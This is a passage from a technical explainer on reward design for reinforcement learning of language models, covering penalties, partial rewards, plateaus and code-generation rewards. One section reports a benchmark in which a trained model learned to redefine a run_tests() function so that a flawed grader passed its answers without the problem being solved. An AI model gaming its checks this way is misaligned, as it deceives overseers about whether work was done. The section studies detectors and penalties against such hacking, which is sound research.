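| 2.9 | 1.25 times | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 times | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

The third row is an exception to the simple rule. The penalty was too large for the starting model, but the model kept answering. Its accuracy rose past the required 75% within 40 steps, while it was still attempting answers. With a penalty of four times break-even, accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before the model stopped answering.

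The model also didn't choose whether to abstain according to how likely it was to solve each problem. Under the largest penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight samples before training. Under the smaller penalties, it still answered most problems on which its success rate was below the threshold. A network with shared parameters learns a general tendency to answer or abstain, so too large a penalty on hard problems can stop it from answering easy ones.

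### Penalising a shortcut that earns the full reward

Sometimes the penalised behaviour is a shortcut that lets the agent earn the full reward without doing the task. The designer then needs a penalty large enough to make the agent stop trying the shortcut.

A reward-hacking benchmark from December 2025 tested Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw in the grading. The grader called a function named run_tests(), and the model could define its own version to pass without solving the problem. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the flaw. The untrained model exploited or tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of answers. Within 80 to 100 steps of GRPO training, the model had discovered it in every run, and the trained models exploited it in about 79% of answers.

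A correct solution earned a reward of 3, and proper formatting earned another 0.5. The researchers subtracted 3 whenever a detector flagged an answer as a hack, which cancelled the reward for passing. With a perfect detector, hacking stayed at about 0%, and the models solved more problems than models trained without the flaw. Leaving flagged answers out of the update instead was slightly less effective, with 0.9% hacking. A likely reason is that this doesn't discourage related habits, such as redefining the function in an otherwise correct program.

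Real detectors make mistakes, and a penalty equal to the reward leaves no margin for them. If a detector catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is more than the 0.5 for a wrong answer with proper formatting. Hacking took over in one of the three runs with a detector of this accuracy, and the researchers traced the failure to this arithmetic. They suggested a penalty of 4, which would bring the average down to -0.1.

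False alarms matter too, because they lower the score of honest answers. If the detector flags a share d of hacks and a share f of honest answers, a hack earns less than an honest failure only if

P > R / (d − f).

For a detector that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, the penalty must exceed 3.75. At 70% accuracy, it must exceed 7.5. The experimental results don't match this formula closely. In runs with a 70% accurate detector and a penalty of 3, hacking never passed 20% of answers. There were three runs per setting, so luck may explain the result in some of them.

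The more consistent effect of a poor detector was weaker programming. Across the penalised runs, detector accuracy correlated with the share of problems solved at 0.75. When another language model acted as the detector, it was right only about half the time during training but caught 85% to 95% of hacks. Penalties based on its judgements still held hacking down, but the trained models solved significantly fewer problems. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so each false alarm discourages every token in a good program. At equal detector accuracy, leaving out flagged answers reduced performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalising them did, but hacking broke out in four of the runs that left answers out and only one of the penalised runs.

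### Choosing the size and the timing

The break-even penalty for failure is pR/(1 − p), where p is the starting policy's measured success rate when it tries and R is the reward for success. The penalty should be well below this number, because the agent can stop trying even when the penalty is slightly below break-even. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to judge whether programs were correct. A verdict of "correct" earned a fixed reward whether or not it was right, while a verdict of "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input that exposed the bug. When finding the bug earned 1.25 times as much on average as the safe verdict, the share of buggy programs that one model called buggy fell from 66% to 1% within 20 steps and had recovered only to 39% by step 100. The training set also contained correct programs, and learning to call those "correct" spread to the buggy ones.

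Both models kept looking for bugs at twice the safe payoff, but at three times they called about half of the correct programs buggy. So a factor of about two is a reasonable first choice when the same decision appears on both kinds of problem. When the success rate is low, this means a penalty of about half the break-even value. An unnecessarily large penalty also widens the reward range, which shrinks the spacing between the other levels.

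If the designer wants a penalty that is too large for the starting policy, they can add it later in training. A penalty of 0.1 is too large for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, but at 20% the limit is 0.25, more than twice that penalty. The best evidence for waiting comes from another of Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. The model always earned something for claiming that the conclusion follows, but to show that it doesn't, the model had to produce a list that a checker would accept.

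In one experiment, a model first trained for 200 steps on a reward given only for proofs and lists that passed the check, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. The reward was then changed to one under which attempts by the original model would have earned 8% less than the safe claim. In all three runs, the model kept giving the honest verdict at least 67% of the time. Models trained on the second reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before rising to between 20% and 47% after 160 steps.

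A control experiment on an easier version of the task shows that runs recover because the agent improves. Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at the starting model's success rate, regardless of their quality. When attempts were worth 5% less than the safe claim, all four runs with the checker dipped and then recovered, while all four with the lottery collapsed. Improvement can offset only a small penalty, since runs with the checker also collapsed when attempts were worth 20% less.

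These experiments used models with 3 billion parameters, and Malegaonkar and colleagues didn't test a delayed penalty on the invisible path, so for control tasks the advice is based mainly on the arithmetic. This advice doesn't conflict with the schedule that He and colleagues used, which shrinks penalties and rewards together and so doesn't change the break-even accuracy.

Delaying a penalty makes less sense when the penalty is for taking a shortcut. An accurate detector rarely penalizes legitimate attempts, so the penalty doesn't discourage the agent from trying the task. Without the penalty, the programming models found the flaw in fewer than 100 steps. The benchmark applied its penalties from the first step.

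## Why a partial reward can keep the policy from the full reward

A partial reward can lead an agent to learn part of the task and then almost never produce the complete solution, which would earn more. This failure is less obvious than the one caused by too large a penalty, which can stop the agent from trying at all. In the coding example, the first updates make the fully correct program less likely, even though it has the highest reward and the largest advantage.

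### Probability times advantage

Leaving out the learning rate, the earlier formula for the expected change in a logit (probability times advantage) gives, for the coding example:

- fully correct program: 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.0162
- partly correct program: 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284
- each wrong program: 0.01 × (−0.38) = −0.0038

The fully correct program's advantage is 14% larger, but the partly correct program is 20 times as likely, so the partly correct program's logit rises about 17.5 times as fast. For tasks with many steps, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives the same product of probability and advantage, multiplied by a factor for how often the agent visits the state. The logit of a good action therefore rises even more slowly when the agent rarely visits the state where that action is available.

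The fully correct program's logit does rise, but its probability can still fall, because the softmax depends on how each logit compares with the others. The change in an output's log-probability is the change in its own logit minus the average change over all outputs, weighted by their probabilities:

change in log π(y) = π(y) A(y) − Σ π(z)² A(z), summing over all outputs z.

Here the average is 0.01 × 0.0162 + 0.20 × 0.284 + 0.79 × (−0.0038) = 0.054. Subtracting it from 0.0162 gives −0.038, so the fully correct program becomes about 3.8% less likely per unit of training time. Training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so one unit is 10 updates at a learning rate of 0.1.

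Repeating the calculation with other partial rewards gives:

| Partial reward | Average reward | Change in the full program's logit | Average change in logits | Change in the full program's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | -0.62 | 0.0162 | 0.0540 | -0.038 |
| 0 | -0.78 | 0.0178 | 0.0296 | -0.012 |
| -0.5 | -0.88 | 0.0188 | 0.0144 | +0.004 |
| -1 | -0.98 | 0.0198 | -0.0008 | +0.021 |

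Lowering the partial reward helps the fully correct program by slowing the rise of the partly correct program's logit. It hardly changes how fast the fully correct program's own logit rises. The fully correct program starts to gain probability only if the partial reward is below about -0.37. When most outputs earn -1, a partial reward of 0 is well above average, so it still gives the partly correct program credit.

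These figures depend on the partly correct program being a single output with 20% of the probability. If 20 different partly correct programs had 1% each, each of their logits would rise by only 0.0142, and the fully correct program's log-probability would rise by 0.016 instead of falling. The difference comes from the squared probabilities in the formula, which give most weight to outputs that are individually common. A language model spreads its partly correct answers over many texts, but the probabilities of similar texts depend on shared parameters and tend to rise and fall together, so these texts can behave like one common output.

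### How the plateau forms

Following the average updates forward in time, without sampling noise, gives these probabilities:

| Training time | Partly correct program (partial reward 0.8) | Fully correct program (partial reward 0.8) | Fully correct program (partial reward -1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 64% | 0.48% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.16% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 96% | 0.06% | 1.7% |
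| 100 | 99.4% | 0.009% | 99% |

With a partial reward of 0.8, the average reward climbs from -0.62 to 0.59 in the first 10 units of time, so training would seem to be going well from the reward curve. With a partial reward of -1, there is little visible progress for the first 20 units, but the probability of the fully correct program then reaches 50% at about time 52 and 90% at about time 58.

The fully correct program can gain probability early in training and still lose it later. With a partial reward of -0.5, its probability peaks barely above 1% and falls to 0.57% by time 20, when the partly correct program has 67%. The partly correct program's logit rises four times as fast from the start. As that program becomes more common, it raises the average change in logits above the change in the fully correct program's logit, so the fully correct program loses probability. At the start of training,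 the partly correct program's logit rises faster than the fully correct program's at any partial reward above about -0.85.

On the plateau, the fully correct program's logit hardly moves. At time 100 its advantage is about 0.21 and its probability is 0.009%, so the logit rises by only 0.00002 per unit of time. Its probability still keeps falling, almost entirely because of sampled wrong programs. The probability they lose goes to the partly correct program, which is already common. With exact gradients, the fully correct program would still be losing probability after a billion units of time. The plateau is this long because there are 79 wrong programs, each nearly as common as the fully correct one, and all of them lose probability at almost the same rate.

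Earlier work describes the same effect. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a simulation in which a badly initialised policy stayed near a suboptimal action for about 8 million iterations. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this effect a gravity well. It shows that an update rule avoids the effect if the best action always gains at least as much probability as any other action. Softmax policy gradient can easily break that condition when the policy rarely chooses the best action.

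Another option is to change the algorithm instead of the reward. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) weight each sample according to the product of its advantage and its surprisal, which is higher for less likely actions. This preserves the influence of rare successes and removes most of the influence of rare failures, which would otherwise push probability towards the common action. They prove that, in a limiting version of the method, the time the policy needs to leave the neighbourhood of a suboptimal action grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio, whereas with the standard method it can be exponentially long. In their experiments on a small image-classification bandit, the new method recovered faster from bad starting points.

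The initial variance of the reward does not predict the plateau. It is 0.54 here and only 0.04 with a partial reward of -1, yet the run with -1 succeeds. Shang and colleagues point out the same reversal in their setting. Here, the variance falls as the policy settles on the partly correct output, reaching about 0.02 by time 100.

### Making failure worse

If a designer punishes wrong programs more heavily to escape the plateau, the advantages of the fully and partly correct programs become proportionally closer. When wrong programs earn -10 instead of -1, the average reward drops to -7.73, and the advantages become 8.73 for the fully correct program and 8.53 for the partly correct one. These differ by only 2.3%, compared with 14% before. The partly correct program's logit rises 19.5 times as fast as the fully correct one's, close to the factor of 20 that would apply if both earned the same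 reward.

The change reduces the gap between full and partial success from 10% of the reward range to 1.8%. The larger rewards also make every update larger, so dividing them by 5.5, which restores the original range of 2, makes the comparison fair. The fully correct program's log-probability then falls by 0.043 per unit of time instead of 0.038. The change does more harm later, on the plateau, where the reward gap between partial and full success is 0.036 instead of 0.2.

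### A proof that the delay can be arbitrarily long

Shang and colleagues prove that, in a simple bandit, a partial reward can delay training by any amount of time. Each output has its own logit, and training follows the exact gradient in infinitesimally small steps. One output is best, one is mediocre and has a positive reward, and all the others share a reward of 0 or less. The proof compares how long training takes to get close to the best reward under the original reward function and under one where the mediocre output earns no more than the bad ones.

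If p₀ is the starting probability of the best output, then

- with the mediocre reward, the time is at least a constant × p₀^(−14/13)
- with the mediocre reward removed, the time is at most another constant × p₀^(−1).

As p₀ approaches zero, the difference between these times grows without limit.

In the proof, the probabilities go through the same stages as in the coding example. While the average reward is below the mediocre reward, the mediocre output's logit grows so much faster than the best output's that the best output loses probability. This continues at least until the combined probability of all outputs other than the mediocre one has shrunk to the order of p₀^(14/13). The policy is then almost deterministic, so the gradient is tiny, and the time needed to leave the plateau is at least inversely proportional to that remaining probability. Without the mediocre reward, every output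 except the best has a negative advantage throughout training, so the best output gains probability from the start.

The theorem's assumptions are much more extreme than the coding example. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and -1, the wrong outputs must together start with 4% to 8% of the probability, and the best output must start below about one in a million. That leaves at least 92% for the mediocre output.

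The guaranteed slowdown is also small unless p₀ is extremely small. Making the best output a million times rarer multiplies the ratio between the two bounds by less than 3. With the theorem's constants and a target reward of 0.9, the lower bound exceeds the upper one only when p₀ is below about 10^−78. The theorem therefore shows that the delay can be arbitrarily long, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of real delays.

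The simulations are better evidence for ordinary starting probabilities. Shang and colleagues trained softmax policies with exact gradients on rewards of 1, 0.8 and -1, then repeated each run with the 0.8 lowered to -1. With the reward of 0.8, the policy first concentrated on the output that earned it and stalled there, while with -1 it moved directly to the best output. The difference in training time grew as the best output's starting probability fell. Runs with sampled gradients showed similar trends, as did some of their language model runs, which the next section covers.

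The same result applies when a grader mistakenly gives partial credit to a worthless output. Suppose a program that only prints the expected test results receives a reward of 0.8. A correct program receives more, but the worthless one can still delay training, just as a half-finished program would.

### Similarity between partial and full success

The calculations so far assume that reinforcing a partly correct program has no direct effect on the fully correct program's logit. When outputs share features, as in Shang and colleagues' version of the formula, the change in an output's logit is

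Σ π(z) A(z) × (inner product of the feature vectors of z and y), summing over all outputs z.

Suppose all the vectors in the coding example have length 1, and only those of the partly and fully correct programs overlap, with an inner product of s. The fully correct program's logit now changes by 0.0162 + 0.284s. If s is 0.2, the change is 0.073, and the program's log-probability initially rises by 0.018 per unit of time instead of falling by 0.038. It initially rises for any s above about 0.14.

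But weak similarity helps only at first. Once the partly correct program has nearly all the probability, the average change in logits is almost the same as the change in its own logit. The fully correct program can then avoid losing probability only if reinforcing the partly correct program raises the fully correct program's logit by at least as much as the partly correct one's. This requires the inner product of the two programs' vectors to be at least the squared length of the partly correct program's vector, which is impossible for two different vectors of equal length.

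Shang and colleagues prove that the mediocre reward does no lasting harm when the inner product is larger than that but smaller than the squared length of the best output's vector. The training time is then at most proportional to 1/p₀, as it is when they remove the mediocre reward in the original setting. If the two outputs are similar enough, removing the mediocre reward can prevent success, because each update against the mediocre output also pushes the best one down.

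Features that point in opposing directions have the reverse effect, because every gain for the mediocre output directly lowers the best output's logit and lengthens the delay. Shang and colleagues also construct cases in which the average reward never exceeds the mediocre reward, even though some parameter setting would make the policy choose the best output almost every time. A plateau that would eventually end if each output had its own logit can therefore be permanent when outputs share parameters.

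In their simulation of this effect, the policy initially gave the best output a probability of 5% and the mediocre one 50%. When the angle between the two outputs' feature vectors was 90°, the policy stalled on the mediocre output, and at 135° it stalled for longer. At 45°, the mediocre output attracted less probability and didn't prevent the policy from learning the best one.

Rewarding a program that fails on a single unusual input is probably less risky than rewarding one that hard-codes the expected results, because the first program probably shares many more features with the correct program. These are guesses, since the theory uses fixed feature vectors, while a language model's features change during training.

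### When noise decides between two good options

Training with exact gradients plateaus when the policy starts out more likely to produce the partly correct output than the fully correct one. With sampled rewards, training can plateau even when the two outputs start out equally likely.

This happens in Lattimore's example of two nearly equal options among many poor ones. The best option has a gap of 0, the runner-up a small gap Δ, and every poor option a gap of 1. All start with the same probability, and the rewards of the two good options are noisy, with a standard deviation of 1. Let π₁ and π₂ be the probabilities of the best option and the runner-up, and let R be the policy's current expected loss per round compared with always choosing the best option. Leaving out the learning rate,

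expected change in (logit of the best − logit of the runner-up) = π₂Δ + (π₁ − π₂)R.

The term π₂Δ always favours the best option. The term (π₁ − π₂)R favours either the best option or the runner-up, whichever is currently more likely, and it is largest early in training, when poor options are still common and R is high. Suppose Δ is 0.1, the best option has 10% of the probability, the runner-up has 15% and the poor options share the remaining 75%. R is then 0.765, and the formula gives 0.015 − 0.038 = −0.023, so on average the runner-up's lead grows even though it is the worse option.

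From an equal start, the runner-up can get ahead only because of noise, when a few lucky rewards favor it while the poor options are still disappearing. Lattimore's approximation for this early phase treats the best option's lead as normally distributed. The lead's mean and standard deviation grow at the same exponential rate, and their ratio approaches 2Δ/√η, where η is the learning rate. For a gap Δ of 0.1, this implies that the runner-up comes out ahead about 26% of the time at a learning rate of 0.1, and about 2% of the time at 0.01. These figures are rough, but they illustrate why the learning rate has to be of the order of Δ² to make the wrong outcome unlikely.

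With only two options, there are no poor options to amplify a chance lead, and a rate just below Δ is enough. R equals π₂Δ, so the formula simplifies to 2π₁π₂Δ, which is always positive.

Lattimore proves that if the learning rate is larger than a constant times Δ², expected regret can grow in proportion to nΔ over n rounds. By the time the poor options' probabilities are negligible, the best option's probability may be below 1/n. It then has at least an even chance of staying below 50% for the rest of the run. The agent loses only Δ in reward per round, but the designer loses much more if that small gap is the difference between a program that works and one that doesn't.

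A learning rate η of at most Δ²/(8 log(2n²)) limits regret to the order of k log(k) log(n)/η, where Δ is the reward gap, n is the number of rounds and k is the number of options. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the highest rate allowed is about 0.00004, less than 1/2,000 of the two-option limit. With 20 options, the regret bound at that rate is larger than the most an agent could lose in a million rounds, so it is informative only for much longer runs.

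The negative result requires the number of options to grow at least with the logarithm of n/Δ, and Lattimore's simulations suggest that three options aren't enough to cause the problem. The proof applies only to the continuous-time approximation, which includes noise in the rewards but averages out the random choice of actions. The evidence for the ordinary algorithm is the simulations mentioned earlier, which used a gap of 0.002 and 40 runs at each of six learning rates.

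The failure isn't permanent either. In *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jia and Ouyang (2026) extend the earlier result on eventual convergence to the continuous-time version. They also prove logarithmic regret for learning rates up to about 2Δ/k when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Their regret bound includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of options, although the learning-rate limit looks much more generous than Δ². For 81 options with gaps of 0.1 and 1 and a learning rate at half the limit, the constant is about 10^110, so the guarantee is uninformative for any practical run.

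### Spacing and the safe learning rate

For the ordinary algorithm, Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves an upper bound that shows how spacing matters. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret stays logarithmic in the number of rounds if

η ≤ (smallest gap)² / (120 × largest gap × log(nk)).

The table applies this limit to four sets of rewards, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with 81 options and a million rounds:

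| Full, partial and wrong rewards | Smallest gap after rescaling | Learning rate covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, -10 | 0.018 | 0.00000015 |
| 1, 0.8, -1 | 0.1 | 0.0000046 |
| 1, 0, -1 | 0.5 | 0.00011 |
| 1, -1, -1 | 1 | 0.00046 |

Lowering the partial reward from 0.8 to 0 raises the learning-rate limit by a factor of 25, while lowering the reward for wrong outputs from -1 to -10 cuts it by a factor of 30. When every option except the best has the same reward, the smallest and largest gaps are equal, and the limit is proportional to the gap instead of its square. The rates in the table are sufficient, but training often works at much higher ones. Lattimore thinks the logarithm might be avoidable but the squared gap probably isn't, unless the ordinary algorithm behaves better than its continuous-time version.

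The guarantee also assumes that all options start equally likely, so the agent initially samples the best of 81 options in about 1.2% of rounds. The last row is a pass-or-fail reward, which has the widest spacing but is useful only if the starting policy sometimes succeeds.

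## Deciding whether to reward partial success in language-model training

A model that never fully succeeds can still learn from partial rewards, but it may learn only part of the task. Some experiments on language models have favored partial rewards and others have not.

### Two instructions in one prompt

Shang and colleagues tested this with writing instructions that a program can check. They added the same two instructions from the IFBench benchmark to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 answers per prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the answer followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

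| Instructions | Starting success rates | 0.5 for each | 1 only for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with a verb; begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet | One much higher | Learned only the easier one | Learned both in about half of runs, neither in the rest |
| Include exactly 13 numbers; put each word on a new line | Similar | Learned both | Learned both |
| Use every standard punctuation mark; mention at least seven names from a list | One much higher | Learned both | Learned both |
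| Start with a verb; count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7 | One much higher, both together near zero | Learned both | Learned neither |

The verb and alphabet instructions show the stall that the theorem in the previous section predicts. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also stalled when it had to use at least five pronouns and begin each sentence with the last word of the one before. OLMo-2-1B-Instruct did too when each sentence had to be exactly five words longer than the last. With instructions of similar difficulty, both rewards tended to work on these models too.

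But unequal starting rates alone don't determine which reward works better. The table pairs "Start with a verb" once with multiples of 7 and once with alphabetical order, using the same model, and the better reward is different each time. A likely reason is that a list of multiples of 7 fits into almost any answer, while putting words in alphabetical order means giving up normal prose. A model that has learned to open with a verb is no closer to producing the alphabet pattern.

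Unlike the all-or-nothing reward, the partial reward also reinforces answers that follow only the harder instruction. If 1% of answers follow that instruction but only 0.01% follow both, the partial reward gives the model a hundred times as many rewarded examples of it to learn from.

Once every answer in a group follows the easier instruction, the only rewards left are 0.5 and 1, which standard GRPO treats like 0 and 1. So if a run stalls at this point, the cause is that its samples contain too few full successes, a problem that arose earlier, while the model was learning the easier instruction.

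The all-or-nothing runs succeeded only half the time, and results differed even between runs with the same random seed because GPU calculations aren't exactly repeatable. Comparing the rewards using one run of each would therefore have been unreliable, since either could have looked better.

### Hand-set levels for programs

Programs come with natural partial credit, because a program can fail in more or less serious ways. The designers of *CodeRL* (2022) and several systems that followed it fixed a reward by hand for each kind of result. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives these levels:

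| Result | Reward | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | -1 | 0 |
| Crashes when run | -0.6 | 0.2 |
| Runs but fails a test | -0.3 | 0.35 |
| Passes every test | 1 | 1 |

These rewards are meant to lead the model towards valid code before it can write correct code. The gap between the top two rewards is 65% of the range, and a program that fails one test earns no more than a program that fails all of them. Papers seem to have copied these values from earlier work. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) uses the same four rewards and justifies them only by citing previous papers.

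Models trained this way learned to write code that compiles, but *CodeRL*'s programs still often crashed. *StepCoder* (2024) similarly reports fewer compilation errors but persistent crashes and failed tests. These results would be expected if training stalled at the lower reward levels, but also if compilation errors were simply easier to fix, and neither comparison distinguishes between the two explanations.

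*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a riskier design. A program earns 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without crashing, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. It can then earn up to 0.4 more in proportion to the tests it passes. The design is meant to discourage crashes and programs with no output, which accounted for many of the model's failures. But a program that prints one arbitrary word earns 60% of the full reward.

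Suppose the model can write either a safe program that runs but prints a wrong answer, or an ambitious one that passes every test with probability p and otherwise crashes. By the break-even rule for penalties, the ambitious program has the higher expected reward under the 2023 levels if p is above 0.3/1.6, or 19%. Under the *SecureCodeRL* levels, that threshold rises to 0.4/0.8, or 50%.

### Why the share of tests passed can mislead

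The obvious alternative to hand-set levels is the pass rate, the fraction of a problem's tests that a program passes. It needs no tuning and gives many distinct rewards. In a controlled comparison, though, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found no lasting benefit from it. They trained three models for 768 steps on about 3,500 programming problems, with 16 samples per problem, and changed only the reward. Besides GRPO they used RLOO, which takes the average of the other answers in the group as its baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives results on 403 new problems:

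| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The pass@16 differences are only seven to nine problems each, but all four favour the all-or-nothing reward. With GRPO on the DeepSeek model, the pass-rate run led clearly at first and then lost its lead. The early lead was much smaller with RLOO.

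A lack of signal can't explain this, since 78% of the groups that produced any update contained three or more distinct pass rates. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates. They collected 392 problems for which no sampled program passed every test but a stronger model had provided a correct solution. One small update with the pass-rate reward hardly changed the probability of the correct solution. When they added a correct program to the group, the same kind of update clearly raised that probability.

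Programs that take the wrong approach often have high pass rates. In one problem, the program must compute the product of all the numbers in a grid except one. A brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time on the large ones, and making it correct would require a different algorithm. Another program took a better approach but failed every test because of a logical error. Training on the pass rate makes the model more likely to write the brute-force program and less likely to take the better approach.

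A language model judged whether each failed program needed only a small fix or took a fundamentally wrong approach. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds of failure. On 36.5% of those 318, the best-scoring program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable program. On 57.4% of all 392, at least one program with a wrong approach had a positive advantage while a fixable program had a negative one. These figures depend on the judge's labels, but the measured updates support the same conclusion without them.

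### Weighting tests by difficulty

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the number of easy tests, meaning tests that over 80% of the model's programs pass. For 53% of the problems in a standard programming set, more than 90% of the tests were already easy for Qwen3-8B before training.

One of their examples has 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of sampled programs, and one hard test, passed by 20%. A program passes 90 of the easy tests and the hard one. Its pass rate is 91/101, or 0.90, but the group's average is 0.94. So the program has a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely even though it solved the test that most programs fail.

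Their method, VeRPO, gives each test its own weight:

weight = exp(−αρ) / (number of tests of similar difficulty),

where ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, and α, which they set to 2, controls how much harder tests count. A smooth curve does the counting, so tests with nearly the same ρ count almost fully towards each other's total. In the example, each easy test gets a weight of 0.0015 and the hard test gets 0.67. The program now scores 0.81 against a group average of 0.28. The weights change during training, because tests become easier as the model improves.

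VeRPO also adds a separate reward for passing every test, which restores the gap between perfect and nearly perfect programs. If the reward is only the pass rate, a program that passes 100 of 101 tests scores below a perfect one by just 1% of the reward range. Adding a bonus of 1 for passing every test widens that gap to about 50% of the range.

The weighting assumes that a program that passes hard tests is closer to correct, which isn't always true. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a program that passes 50 of 100 easy tests and 5 of 10 hard ones scores three times as high as one that passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, even though a program that fails half of the easy tests may just be a bad one.

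The main results are for training in which the model gets up to four attempts at each problem and sees the test results after each. Averaged over six benchmark scores, VeRPO beat GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward by 3.1 points. With a single attempt, the advantage was 1.3 points. The table shows what each part contributed in the four-attempt setting with Qwen3-8B:

| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
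|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, GRPO | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| Plain pass rate alone | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| VeRPO without any partial credit | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Full-pass reward plus plain pass rate | 35.8 | 32.0 |
| Full-pass reward plus difficulty weights, no correction for numbers | 35.1 | 30.6 |
| Complete VeRPO | 40.4 | 33.1 |

VeRPO beats GRPO by 8.8 points on Codeforces. About 3 of those points remain when the partial credit is removed, so they come from VeRPO's other settings, such as a full-pass reward that shrinks by 5% with each attempt. The weighted partial credit adds nearly 6 points, while using the plain pass rate instead would add only 1. Each result is a single figure with no spread across seeds, so differences of about a point may be noise.

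### Where the studies disagree

Both groups found that the plain pass rate, used alone, does no better than an all-or-nothing reward, but they disagree about whether weighting the tests better would help. Li and colleagues also tried weighting tests by difficulty and got a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%, no better than the plain pass rate.

Both groups trained Qwen3-4B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference in their results. On that model, VeRPO beat the all-or-nothing reward by 3.5 points on average, while the plain pass rate lost to it by 2.2. The estimator may explain part of the difference, because VeRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation and scored about 2 points lower on Codeforces when Wang and colleagues added that division. The estimator can't explain all of the difference, because the pass rate brought no gain even with RLOO, which also omits the division.

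The reward itself is the more likely cause. Li and colleagues used other models' results to sort tests into three fixed bands of difficulty. They didn't correct for the number of easy tests or give a separate reward for passing every test. Wang and colleagues' version without the correction did almost no better than giving no partial credit. The number of attempts probably matters too, since VeRPO's advantage was much smaller with one attempt than with four, and Li and colleagues allowed only one.

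Results also appear to conflict on whether to train on the pass rate first and switch to full passes later. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes tasks on which no sampled program passed every test. Training only on full passes failed, and training only on the pass rate produced quick improvement that then stopped. Starting with the pass rate and then switching to full passes worked, even though fewer than 1% of the model's attempts passed every test at the time of the switch. Li and colleagues tried the same sequence, switching after 256 steps, and saw no gain.

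Partial credit probably made little difference to Li and colleagues' DeepSeek model because most of its training problems were within reach without it. By the end of training, the model could solve about three quarters of them under either reward, and the two runs disagreed on only 97 of 3,521. A partial-credit warm-up helps mainly when the model's samples contain no full successes.

### Credit for resembling a correct answer

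A program can fail every test even if one small fix would make it correct. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) therefore score failed attempts by their similarity to successful ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code over several turns. An attempt that ends in a wrong answer earns a reward of 0.5 times the average similarity between its code and the code of the correct attempts in the same group. They measure similarity with a separate embedding model, which turns text into vectors.

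A failed attempt can therefore never receive more than half the reward of a successful one. If a group contains no correct attempt, the method gives no partial credit, so it can't help a model that always fails and only adds information to groups that already have a signal.

The complete method averaged 51.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 49.8% for GRPO, but in addition to using the similarity reward, it scores each turn separately and discounts later rewards. Adding the similarity reward to those two changes raised the average on two benchmarks from 45.3% to 46.9%. Scoring turns separately, without the discount or the similarity reward, gave 46.2%, so the evidence for the similarity reward is weak. The similarity reward could also discourage an unusual approach that failed because of a small mistake, since the code would look unlike the group's correct code.

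### Rubrics with many levels

There may be no test to run on open-ended answers. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 questions from scientific documents, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. A language model that could see the source document scored each answer on every criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of points earned. Even if each criterion is either met or not met, 5 criteria allow up to 32 reward levels, and 10 allow up to 1,024.

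Splitting the score also reduces noise if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent. The noise variance of the total is that of one criterion divided by

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

This divisor is 10 with ten equal criteria but only 3.3 with one criterion of weight 5 and five of weight 1, so letting one criterion dominate loses much of the benefit. Errors that the judge makes consistently don't average out.

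After GRPO training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct earned 71.7% of the available points on new questions, compared with 26.1% before training and 41.8% after supervised training alone. Its score rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA Main, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50.1% to 52.9% on the MATH benchmark. GPQA questions have four options, so the model did no better than guessing before training, and some of the gain may come from giving answers in a more usable form.

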